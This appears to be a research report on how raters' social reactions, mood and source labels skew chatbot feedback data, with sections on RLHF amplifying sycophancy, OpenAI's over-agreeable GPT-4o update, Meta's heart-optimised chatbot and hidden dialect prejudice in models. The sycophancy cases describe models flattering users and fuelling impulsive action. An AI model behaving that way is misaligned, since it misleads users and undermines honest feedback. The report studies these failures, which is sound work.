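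These numbers are all hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say clearly that they don't report any measured effect of mood on preference labels. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive posts, and it's unclear how often people who compare chatbot replies work in similar conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's first prediction is that raters' preference for comforting replies will grow as they see more distressing material. A company could easily check this with its records of who rated what and when, but outsiders don't have those records.

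### Unstable ratings and source effects

None of this instability can explain away the experiments that changed only the stated author of a text. They assigned readers at random, so passing moods should have affected both groups about equally. What noise does is make a real difference look smaller relative to the spread of the scores:

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{steady}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

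Reliability here is the share of the variation between people's ratings that would remain if they rated again. In the news experiments, people rated the machine as less biased, by a *d* of about 0.2. If reliability were only one half, the difference in people's steady judgments would be a *d* of about 0.28.

Order effects are a greater worry when one person rates the same words under both labels, as in the TOXIGEN experiment.

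The research on consistency doesn't show whether people's social responses to machines make their ratings unstable, because none of the studies varied whether raters thought the words came from a person or a machine. The PRISM and choice-blindness participants knew they were rating AI replies, the annotators in the layout experiment judged tweets, and the PluriHarms raters judged requests to an AI. Their ratings changed with time, wording and layout, but might have changed just as much for words that nobody connected with a machine.

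Researchers could test whether a chatty manner itself causes offence by asking people to rate the same remark twice, two weeks apart. One group would see the remark come from a plain text tool the first time and from a chatty assistant with a name the second time. A second group would see the two in the opposite order, and a third would see the same source both times. Based on the retest of offence labels, about a quarter of the third group might change their answers on borderline remarks even though the source stayed the same. If the chatty manner causes offence, the first group should switch to "offensive" more often than the third, and the second group should switch away from it more often.

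## Collecting feedback for training when raters react socially

A company that trains a chatbot on ratings can tolerate a lot of carelessness in them, but a reaction that most of its raters share can teach the chatbot the wrong thing. Suppose 80 per cent of raters would really prefer reply A, the cleaner's reference without the tip about the silver, to reply B, which includes the tip. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reply A's lead in score is then the logarithm of the odds:

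$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39$$

If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, the share of recorded choices that favour reply A falls from 80 to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and its lead in log-odds falls to 0.75. Reply A would stay ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels were reversed.

A steady reaction to tone is different. Suppose reply B is also warmer, and that people choose the warmer of two equally good replies 60 per cent of the time. Warmth then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to reply B's score. Reply A can absorb this when the tip is blatant. But suppose the tip is only a faint hint, so that 57 per cent of raters would prefer reply A on content alone:

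| | Blatant tip: share choosing A | A's lead | Faint hint: share choosing A | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 80% | 1.39 | 57% | 0.30 |
| A fifth of labels reversed at random | 68% | 0.75 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Warmth worth 0.41 to reply B | 73% | 0.98 | 47% | −0.11 |

Random errors are a bigger problem than warmth for the blatant tip. With the faint hint, warmth makes the worse reply score higher, as it will whenever the worse reply is the warmer one and the true gap is smaller than 0.41. Collecting more ratings would only make the company more confident that the reply with the hint is better.

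Raters could also react in the opposite way. If a chatty manner makes an insult hurt more, they will mark down chatty replies, and the company will end up with a stiff chatbot whose remarks may be no less demeaning.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a company trains a model on scores like these. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply *y* by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

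$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here *β* is how hard the company pushes for high scores. Suppose that warm and plain replies are equally good, and that half of a model's replies are warm before training. A lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a warm reply by 1.5 when *β* is 1, which makes 60 per cent of replies warm. This rises to 88 per cent when *β* is 5 and 98 per cent when *β* is 10. At that last setting, only 2 per cent of the model's replies are plain, even though raters chose the plainer reply two times in five.

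Shapira and colleagues focus mainly on sycophancy, but their result applies to any behaviour identifiable in a reply. If the company trains the model lightly towards higher scores, a behaviour becomes more common when replies that show it score higher on average. If it trains harder, the few highest-scoring replies matter most, so a handful of very charming replies with a demeaning hint could make such hints more common, even if replies with hints score worse on average. A model that almost never produces such hints has little for training to amplify. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement with the user, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up tested.

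### Two companies that trained on users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users sometimes favour agreeable replies when they rate them.

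The company's tests did not prevent the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and started restoring the earlier version on Monday. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases based on testers' impressions even when other test results are good.

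It's unclear how much of this was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of any single change.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide cleaner evidence from Meta because they varied only one thing. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, which is a plainly social response. They do so for roughly one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, changing the weight on that prediction while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

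When training gave hearts a weight of 0.1, users gave 9.7 per cent more of them than when it gave them no weight. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28 per cent more. Most visibly, the chatbot became more "positive and bubbly", and when the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, it began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Its scores for helpfulness and safety also fell somewhat. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

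The same buttons would record offence, though neither company was trying to measure it. The man who was furious about the tip would have clicked thumbs-down, but if he had believed the tip, he might have clicked thumbs-up for the friendly warning. The cleaner has no button, so user feedback leaves out some of the people whose objections make the tip an alignment failure.

### Who asks for the rating

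Chatbots often ask users for feedback, and people differ in how kindly they respond. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022), an experimental chatbot told users about a party it had been to "in the cloud" and asked questions such as whether they would have gone over to a guest who looked sad. At the end, it asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Among the 195 users with usable answers, ratings were about 0.3 points higher for each step up a 0-to-2 scale of agreeableness.

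This effect is modest. Agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, and agreeableness was measured with just two questions. Agreeable people may also have had better conversations. More worryingly, agreeable people were more likely to listen to the story and leave a rating, and only 307 of the 760 users who were offered the story left one. A company that relies on voluntary ratings may therefore hear too little from the people who would rate its chatbot most harshly.

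Because the chatbot itself questioned every participant, the study can't show whether people would have been franker with someone else. The politeness experiment made that comparison with desktop computers. The effect it found had disappeared by 2022, but a company can cheaply check whether it exists for chatbots. It could send a random tenth of users a form that doesn't come from the chatbot and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

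The type of question may matter more than who asks it. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers chatted with one of six language models and then answered questions from an automated interviewer. In the 1,206 sessions the researchers kept, people who explicitly rated the model gave it an average of 4.58 out of 5. The researchers also had a language model score people's general comments as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), and these scores averaged 1.97. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the two averages are about 90 and about 50.

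The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of answer. Llama had the highest explicit rating (4.71) but the second-lowest score for general comments (1.80), while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest explicit rating (4.38) but the second-highest score for comments (2.06). A company choosing between these two would pick Llama based on the explicit ratings and DeepSeek-R1 based on the comments.

Liu and colleagues believe that interviews bring out what users really think. This is plausible, but a three-point scale turns any lukewarm comment into a 2, so some of the drop may come from the scoring. The same interviewer asked for the comments and the rating, so the gap between them is not evidence that people were being polite to whoever asked.

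### What to ask

Instead of one box marked "harmful", a form could have three separate statements: "I am offended", "Other people would be offended" and "This reply breaks a stated rule", with the rule printed beside it. For the man's request, the rule might forbid replies that demean people because of where they come from. Different combinations of answers would then point to different problems:

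| What the rater reads | "I am offended" | "People from the region would be" | "It breaks the rule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tip, as the man read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tip, read by someone who believes it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sentence that quotes an old prejudice to reject it, skimmed in a hurry | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Advice to pay one worker from the region less, with no reason given | No | Perhaps | Unclear from a single reply |

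In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked for the first two judgments separately, but about harm rather than offence. They recruited 637 people in equal-sized groups by age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Each person answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale, and could say they were unsure. They also marked whether an image was biased, sexually explicit or violent.

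People rated images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and groups differed less when judging harm to others. The probability that a randomly chosen woman rated harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. For harm to others, it was 0.52. The corresponding figures for Black and white raters were 0.57 and 0.53. Closer agreement doesn't make the answers about others more accurate, since raters may share the same guesses about what upsets other people.

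For the third judgment, the researchers had labels from people trained in safety guidelines. These trained raters and two automatic safety filters all passed 307 of the 450 images chosen for possible bias (68 per cent), compared with 38 per cent of the sexual images and 35 per cent of the violent ones. The trained raters and filters also disagreed most with the more diverse group of raters about bias, passing many images that group found harmful. A rule therefore can't replace asking people, at least for this kind of content. The researchers didn't know the trained raters' ages, genders or ethnicities, so they couldn't tell whether the guidelines or the people applying them caused the disagreement.

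For much of their analysis, Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each person's two scores. This is a sensible way to avoid missing harm, but it loses the distinction between a rater who is hurt and one who only thinks someone else would be. That distinction could help detect social responses. If a chatbot's personal manner makes an insult hurt more, it should affect answers to "I am offended" more than judgments about whether a reply breaks a rule. Nobody seems to have tested this.

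Asking raters to explain their ratings would be a much worse test, because most people in the choice-blindness experiment didn't notice they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

### What to show

To measure how much raters react to the speaker, a company could take a few hundred replies from its ordinary rating work and randomly vary whether each is labeled as written by a person or a chatbot, and whether its manner is plain or humanlike. The difference in average ratings between the two labels is the source effect, and the difference between the two manners is the reaction to tone, provided that the replies make the same claims.

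The number of raters depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two equal groups at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people, if each gives one rating. For a *d* of 0.2, about the size of the source effect on perceived bias in news, that's about 390 people per group. The same 780 or so people can test both the label and the manner, if the company splits them evenly between the four combinations. But if it wants to know whether the label matters more for humanlike replies than for plain ones, it needs about 780 people for *each* combination to detect a difference of 0.2, or more than 3,000 in total. A large developer could afford this easily, but most academic experiments are much smaller.

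Each rater should see only one label, because people who see both can guess the purpose of the study. Some companies may be reluctant to lie to their raters about who wrote a reply. They could avoid lying by finding demeaning sentences that people posted online and getting a chatbot to produce the same ones, which would make both labels true.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, show how to vary a chatbot's tone and why it is difficult. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either came to agree with the user or kept presenting both sides. The complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 out of 7, against 3.56 for the neutral one), but made no significant difference to a measure that included how irritated and angry they felt. This is slight evidence against the idea that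 a warmer manner makes people quicker to take offence, though the chatbot never said anything offensive.

Compliments lowered the chatbot's perceived authenticity by 0.54 points when it adopted the user's opinion, but raised it by 0.32 points when it stayed balanced. If reactions to offensive remarks work the same way, a company that subtracts one average effect of tone from every rating will make some ratings less accurate.

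The experiment also has flaws that a company should avoid. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one, at 4.97 against 4.81, so many may barely have noticed the difference. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, and both chatbots wrote new text in every conversation. A company would get a clearer answer by using fixed replies, rewritten in two styles and checked by a separate group of people.

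"Humanlike" also needs a definition. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) list 14 humanlike behaviours, including using "I", claiming to have feelings or a body, and expressing empathy. Their experiment with 1,101 people confirmed that a chatbot seems more human when it does more of these things. In simulated conversations with four models, most of the behaviours usually didn't appear until after the first reply. Raters who see one reply at a time may therefore judge a less humanlike chatbot than the one users complain about, so some of the items they rate should be whole conversations.

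### Whether to correct the ratings

Suppose the company has done all this and found a source effect. In the hypothetical ratings from earlier, people rated the tip 5.5 when it came from the chatbot, 6.0 from a person and 4.0 from a plainer machine. Someone who worries that a humanlike manner inflates offence would correct the 5.5 down to 4.0. Someone who worries that people excuse machines would correct it up to 6.0. They agree on the data and the need for a correction, but disagree on its direction because they are comparing the chatbot with different things.

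If offence is evidence of harm, the company should not adjust the offence rating of 5.5. The rating reflects how offended people were by the chatbot, and an estimate of how they might have reacted to someone else doesn't change that. The company can still ask raters separately whether the reply broke a rule, and correct those answers if the reply's source affects them.

This disagreement is partly about what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three conceptions of their role: extension, evidence and authority. If raters are an extension of the developers, it makes sense to remove any reaction the developers would disown. If ratings are evidence about harm, developers should remove the source effect only when it's misleading. It wouldn't be misleading if, say, a chatbot's slander really does more harm because it reaches more people. If raters have authority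 over how the model should behave, correcting their ratings is like correcting votes. The paper notes that developers' technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

Keeping offence as a separate score is useful whichever view is right, because the estimate of the source effect will be rough. With 390 people per group, the true effect behind a measured *d* of 0.2 could easily be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. If the company stores only corrected ratings, nobody can undo a bad correction later. Meta's researchers trained on three separate scores without trouble, so a company could do the same with offence and broken rules. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each, but that decision would be explicit.

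A company that does want to remove the effect of tone can add a term for it when it trains the reward model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (r_A - r_B) + \lambda\,(t_A - t_B)$$

*P(A)* and *P(B)* are the probabilities that a rater chooses each reply, *t* is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a plain one, and *λ* is the effect of warmth, which the company estimates from the replies whose tone it varied. In the example of the faint hint, *λ* is 0.41, reply B is warm and the observed log-odds are −0.11. Solving for the scores gives reply A its true lead of 0.30. The company then trains on the scores without the tone term. This works only if *λ* is about the same for all replies, and the experiment with compliments suggests that it may not be.

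### Weighting ratings by how rational they seem

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a remedy that needs no experiment on tone. Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula includes a number, *β*, for how reliably raters choose the better reply (this is not the *β* for how hard a company pushes in training). Developers normally use the same *β* for every choice. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability *D* that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower *β* when *D* is high:

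$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold *θ* sets the probability of bias at which the discount becomes substantial, and *k* sets how sharply the discount increases around that point. With *θ* at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a choice with a 20 per cent probability of bias gets a *β* of about 0.95, and one with an 80 per cent probability gets about 0.05.

The discount can overturn a majority. Suppose three raters choose the reply with the faint hint, and the language model flags their choices as probably biased, while a fourth rater chooses the reply without it. When the two replies start with equal scores, each choice shifts the scores in proportion to its *β*. The three raters' choices have a combined *β* of 0.15 and the fourth rater's has 0.95, so the reply without the hint gets the higher score.

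The method worked well on a large set of questions about 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. The researchers simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the right answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training, 1.8 per cent after the usual training on these ratings, and 67.6 per cent after training with the new weights. Compared with the usual training, the new weights improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the language model was best at recognising, but by at most one point for the four it was worst at recognising.

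These questions had right answers, but there's no agreed right answer to how offended someone should be by a hint about the silver. Horter and colleagues also left out questions about stereotyping because they consider it a social bias rather than a cognitive one. So their results don't show that the method would help with the ratings that matter here.

The method might even do harm when applied to ratings of offence. If only people from the cleaner's region recognise the hint, a language model that misses it will probably classify their anger as irrational and discount the most informative ratings in the set. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they want risks paternalism, but say they do so only where psychologists have long established that people make mistakes. No comparable research establishes when offence is a mistake, so a company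 that wants to correct for tone should measure its effect instead of relying on a language model's estimate.

### Using language models as raters

A company could also replace its human raters with language models, which cost far less and don't get tired or feel insulted. But the models may have consistent biases of their own, which would cause the same trouble as a human preference for warmth.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found such a reaction when they compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that most human raters had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged as toxic 12 per cent of those without "you" or a related word and 51 per cent of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Haiku flagged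 "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

All seven models in the study flagged harmless comments more often when the comments addressed somebody. Comments that say "you" might just be ruder, so the researchers rewrote them in the third person and changed nothing else. Among harmless comments deep in a discussion, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28 to 20 per cent, so the word itself accounts for some of the effect.

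Better instructions didn't solve the problem. Haiku's bias made discussions seem to grow more toxic as they went on, although the human ratings showed a slight decline. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made this error larger, and so did giving it more time to reason. A model can also have the bias even when its ratings agree well with human ratings overall. In one comparison, a prompt with eight labelled examples produced the best agreement with human raters but also a larger error than the original prompt.

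Chatbots say "you" all the time, so a model that treated the word as a sign of hostility could rate them very inaccurately. But when Yue and Vance tested Haiku on conversations between people and chatbots, a "you" didn't make it more likely to flag a harmless message, although it flagged messages with three or more such words more often than messages with none. Perhaps "you" is too common in these conversations to seem hostile. Still, a company can't know in advance which other biases a model will have, such as rating slang too harshly or apologies too generously.

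Language models may also be poor substitutes for raters from particular groups. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small model from Google's Gemma family to rate their images. Its ratings were almost unrelated to people's, with a rank correlation of about 0.02. Telling it to answer as a member of a given group raised the correlation to about 0.23, which is still low. Larger models would probably do better.

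Yue and Vance's remedy is to have a language model label everything and people label a random sample that includes more of the items that matter most. The company then uses the human labels to correct the model's. In an invented example, a language model flags 20 per cent of a chatbot's humanlike replies as offensive and 10 per cent of its plain ones. People who check a random sample of each flag 11 percentage points fewer of the humanlike replies than the model did, and 3 points fewer of the plain ones. The corrected figures are 9 and 7 per cent, so most of the apparent difference came from the language model.

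In the news comments, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. But the corrected figures are only as accurate as the human ratings. If the raters who check the sample react to the chatbot's manner, the correction will spread the effect of their reaction to every label, so the company also needs to vary the tone and source of the replies they see.

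## Complaints, audits and public accountability

Companies usually keep the ratings they collect for training private. The public learns of failures from complaints, news stories, incident databases and lawsuits. A failure becomes known this way only if somebody notices it, objects to it and finds someone who will listen.

In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot and a tool that screens job applicants. One week the chatbot insults 10 people, and 8 complain. The same week, the tool marks down 300 applicants because of where they come from, and 3 complain.

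| | Affected | Notice | Object | Are heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Biased screening | 300 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

The insult drew eight complaints and the screening tool three, so the insult looks like the bigger problem, although the tool affected 30 times as many people. If the company knew that 80 per cent of insulted users complain and only 1 per cent of wronged applicants do, it could divide the complaints by those rates and work out that 10 users were insulted and 300 applicants were wronged. But it sees only the complaints, and three complaints could mean that three applicants were wronged or that three thousand were.

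Most of the 300 drop out at the first step, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. Leniency towards machines affects the next step. In the largest American hiring study, people were about a sixth less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased recruiter. If objections fell by the same proportion, a human screener would have drawn about 7 objections here instead of 6. Showing all 300 applicants how the tool had treated them would increase objections much more. The numbers in this example are made up, but the difference in outrage is modest in the real studies too, so more bias probably stays hidden because applicants see only their own results than because they are lenient towards machines.

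### Tay and a quieter prejudice

The failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay was highly visible because anyone could read its posts and send a screenshot to a journalist. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and made it talk like a teenage girl. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and apologised.

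In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found a prejudice in language models that no one could have spotted by reading single replies. Gupta describes their method in *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*. They first asked the models to complete sentences like "A person who is Black tends to be…". People had rated the possible words from −2 (least favourable) to +2 (most favourable), and ChatGPT's choices averaged a very favourable 1.3.

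The researchers then gave the models more than 2,000 tweets in African American English, along with Standard American English versions, and asked for words to describe the writer, without mentioning race. For writers of African American English, ChatGPT's words now averaged −1.2, and typical ones included "suspicious" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook rather than professor. In an imaginary murder case, the models chose the death penalty for about 28 per cent of the defendants who wrote in African American English, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote in Standard American English.

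Nobody could detect that last difference from a handful of cases. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, a researcher who compares two separate sets of cases needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.23 \times 0.77 + 0.28 \times 0.72)}{(0.28 - 0.23)^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

cases in each dialect. One of Tay's posts was enough to start a scandal, whereas a defendant sentenced by one of these models would have no way of knowing that their spelling had counted against them.

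Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but left the hidden prejudice almost unchanged. That makes sense if raters judge one reply at a time, because a single reply suggesting a job as a cook gives them nothing to object to. A company that counted only complaints would see them fall after such training and might conclude it had dealt with the prejudice.

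Companies have since replaced the models that Hofmann's team tested, so these figures don't describe current systems, whose prejudice may differ in size or kind. But the test needs only paired texts and a program to count the answers, so developers and outsiders could repeat it on each new model.

### Asking people without showing them names

Political slant is harder to test in this way because people disagree about what an unslanted answer would be. So Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, participants compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. Each participant made 18 judgments, for a total of 180,126.

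*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants saw this answer as left-leaning. Overall, they saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least.

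Hiding the names stops people from judging a company by its reputation. Someone who has heard that ChatGPT is "woke" can't mark it down for that, and someone who knows Elon Musk's politics can't assume that his company's model, Grok, leans right. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that when the team repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, people judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. They would probably have answered differently if they had seen its name.

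Hiding the models' names doesn't remove every source effect, because participants presumably still knew they were judging AI. If Americans expect all AI to lean left, they will see every model as further left than they would if they thought a person had written its answers. This affects the absolute scores but not the comparisons between models, as long as it shifts all of them equally. Participants saw Google's answer on the death penalty as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as leaning fairly far to the right, so they weren't simply calling everything left-leaning.

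Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This agreement is important because hostile media perception, the tendency of partisans to see coverage as biased against their own side, would by itself have led Democrats to see a right-wing slant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans place a model at −0.5 on a scale where negative means left, and Democrats place it at −0.1. If each party's reading is shifted against its own side by the same amount, *h*, and *s* is the slant that both perceive apart from this shift, then:

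$$s - h = -0.5 \qquad s + h = -0.1$$

This gives *s* = −0.3 and *h* = 0.2. If hostile media perception were the only effect, *s* would be zero and Democrats would place the model at +0.2.

Even so, *s* is only what the two parties agree on, and they can both be wrong. Hall warns that people may see a correct answer as biased or a wrong one as neutral. In 2024, Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done society more harm. An audit that rewarded only neutrality could encourage more answers like that. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, and they don't believe people mistook plain facts for bias. But they plan to test questions with clear factual answers, and Hall thinks even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might strike people as biased.

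The audit shows that companies can change how slanted their models seem. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and rated the answers as better, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

Large surveys like this are too expensive to run often, and their results soon go out of date. For example, OpenAI's models were the most slanted in the first round, but Grok was in the later one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own tests of political bias, which use language models as judges and are much cheaper. However, Hall found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from people's, and he doubts that the public will trust companies to evaluate their own models. Hall is a paid adviser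 to Meta, another AI developer, though on other matters.

Newer models also show signs of slant. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), The Washington Post tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent of the time, but never only right-leaning ones. The account is second-hand and doesn't explain who classified the arguments, so its figures aren't comparable with the survey's.

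### What an accusation of bias does

People are less persuaded by a chatbot once they have heard that it is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to change the participants' minds while staying truthful.

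Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Another group read only that models can have biases, with no direction specified, and that AI companies try to correct them. A control group read nothing.

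| Before the conversation | Average change in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | −1.20 |
| Warning of bias against the participant's party | −0.93 |
| Stronger warning, with photograph | −0.86 |

The stronger warning cut ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 28 per cent (0.34 out of 1.20; 95 per cent interval 16 to 40 per cent). It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the general remark about bias did, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was on the other political side, not only to its flaws. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

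People who had read the stronger warning stayed interested. They wrote more and argued more, at least as judged by a language model that compared the transcripts. ChatGPT wrote new text in every conversation, so participants didn't all see the same words, but its instructions were the same in every group.

The result is another reason to hide names in an audit, because what people have heard about a model can affect how they take its answers. A public count of failures can also affect later counts. After a scandal about one slanted answer, people may expect slant and argue with, and perhaps complain about, answers they would previously have accepted. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't measure complaints, so the effect on complaints is a guess. There is clearer evidence that a false or exaggerated accusation of bias can make a chatbot worse at correcting mistakes.

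### Federal rules on ideological bias

The US government now has rules about ideological bias in the AI it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," and that December the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned it into instructions for federal agencies. Language models that agencies buy must follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

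Agencies judge compliance mostly from documents. They must ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and how the developer trained and tested it, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox. An agency that wants more can ask for the system's hidden instructions or the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Office's instructions set no minimum score for models and will expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

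The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. The June draft dropped the reference to efforts and required them to ensure compliance, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. According to 商傳媒, an industry group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others objected that language models give probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate.

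The final GSA clause on AI contracts took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. It no longer bans embedding partisan judgments. But the government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a significant change that makes a model's output more biased. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that a formal rulemaking process will follow, so the wording could change again.

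Lawyers mostly welcomed the narrower clause, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could apply it to whatever they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left some room for political pressure on vendors, though less than the earlier drafts did.

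The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that following the White House's directives is mandatory and that the department will judge compliance using information from contractors. Its officials get template contract language they can adapt to the risks of each purchase.

These arrangements don't require anyone to ask ordinary readers whether a model seems slanted. The ban on *intentional* partisanship also concerns the developer's motive, which neither a blind survey nor a test of outputs can reveal. Most Americans could see a model as left-leaning even if its developer had done nothing to make it so. If the GSA uses language models to run its automated tests, the results may differ from people's answers, as Hall found.

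In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a separate proposal that would affect AI sold to consumers. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. Truthful statements about the model's aims might be a defence. The public had until the end of July to comment, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

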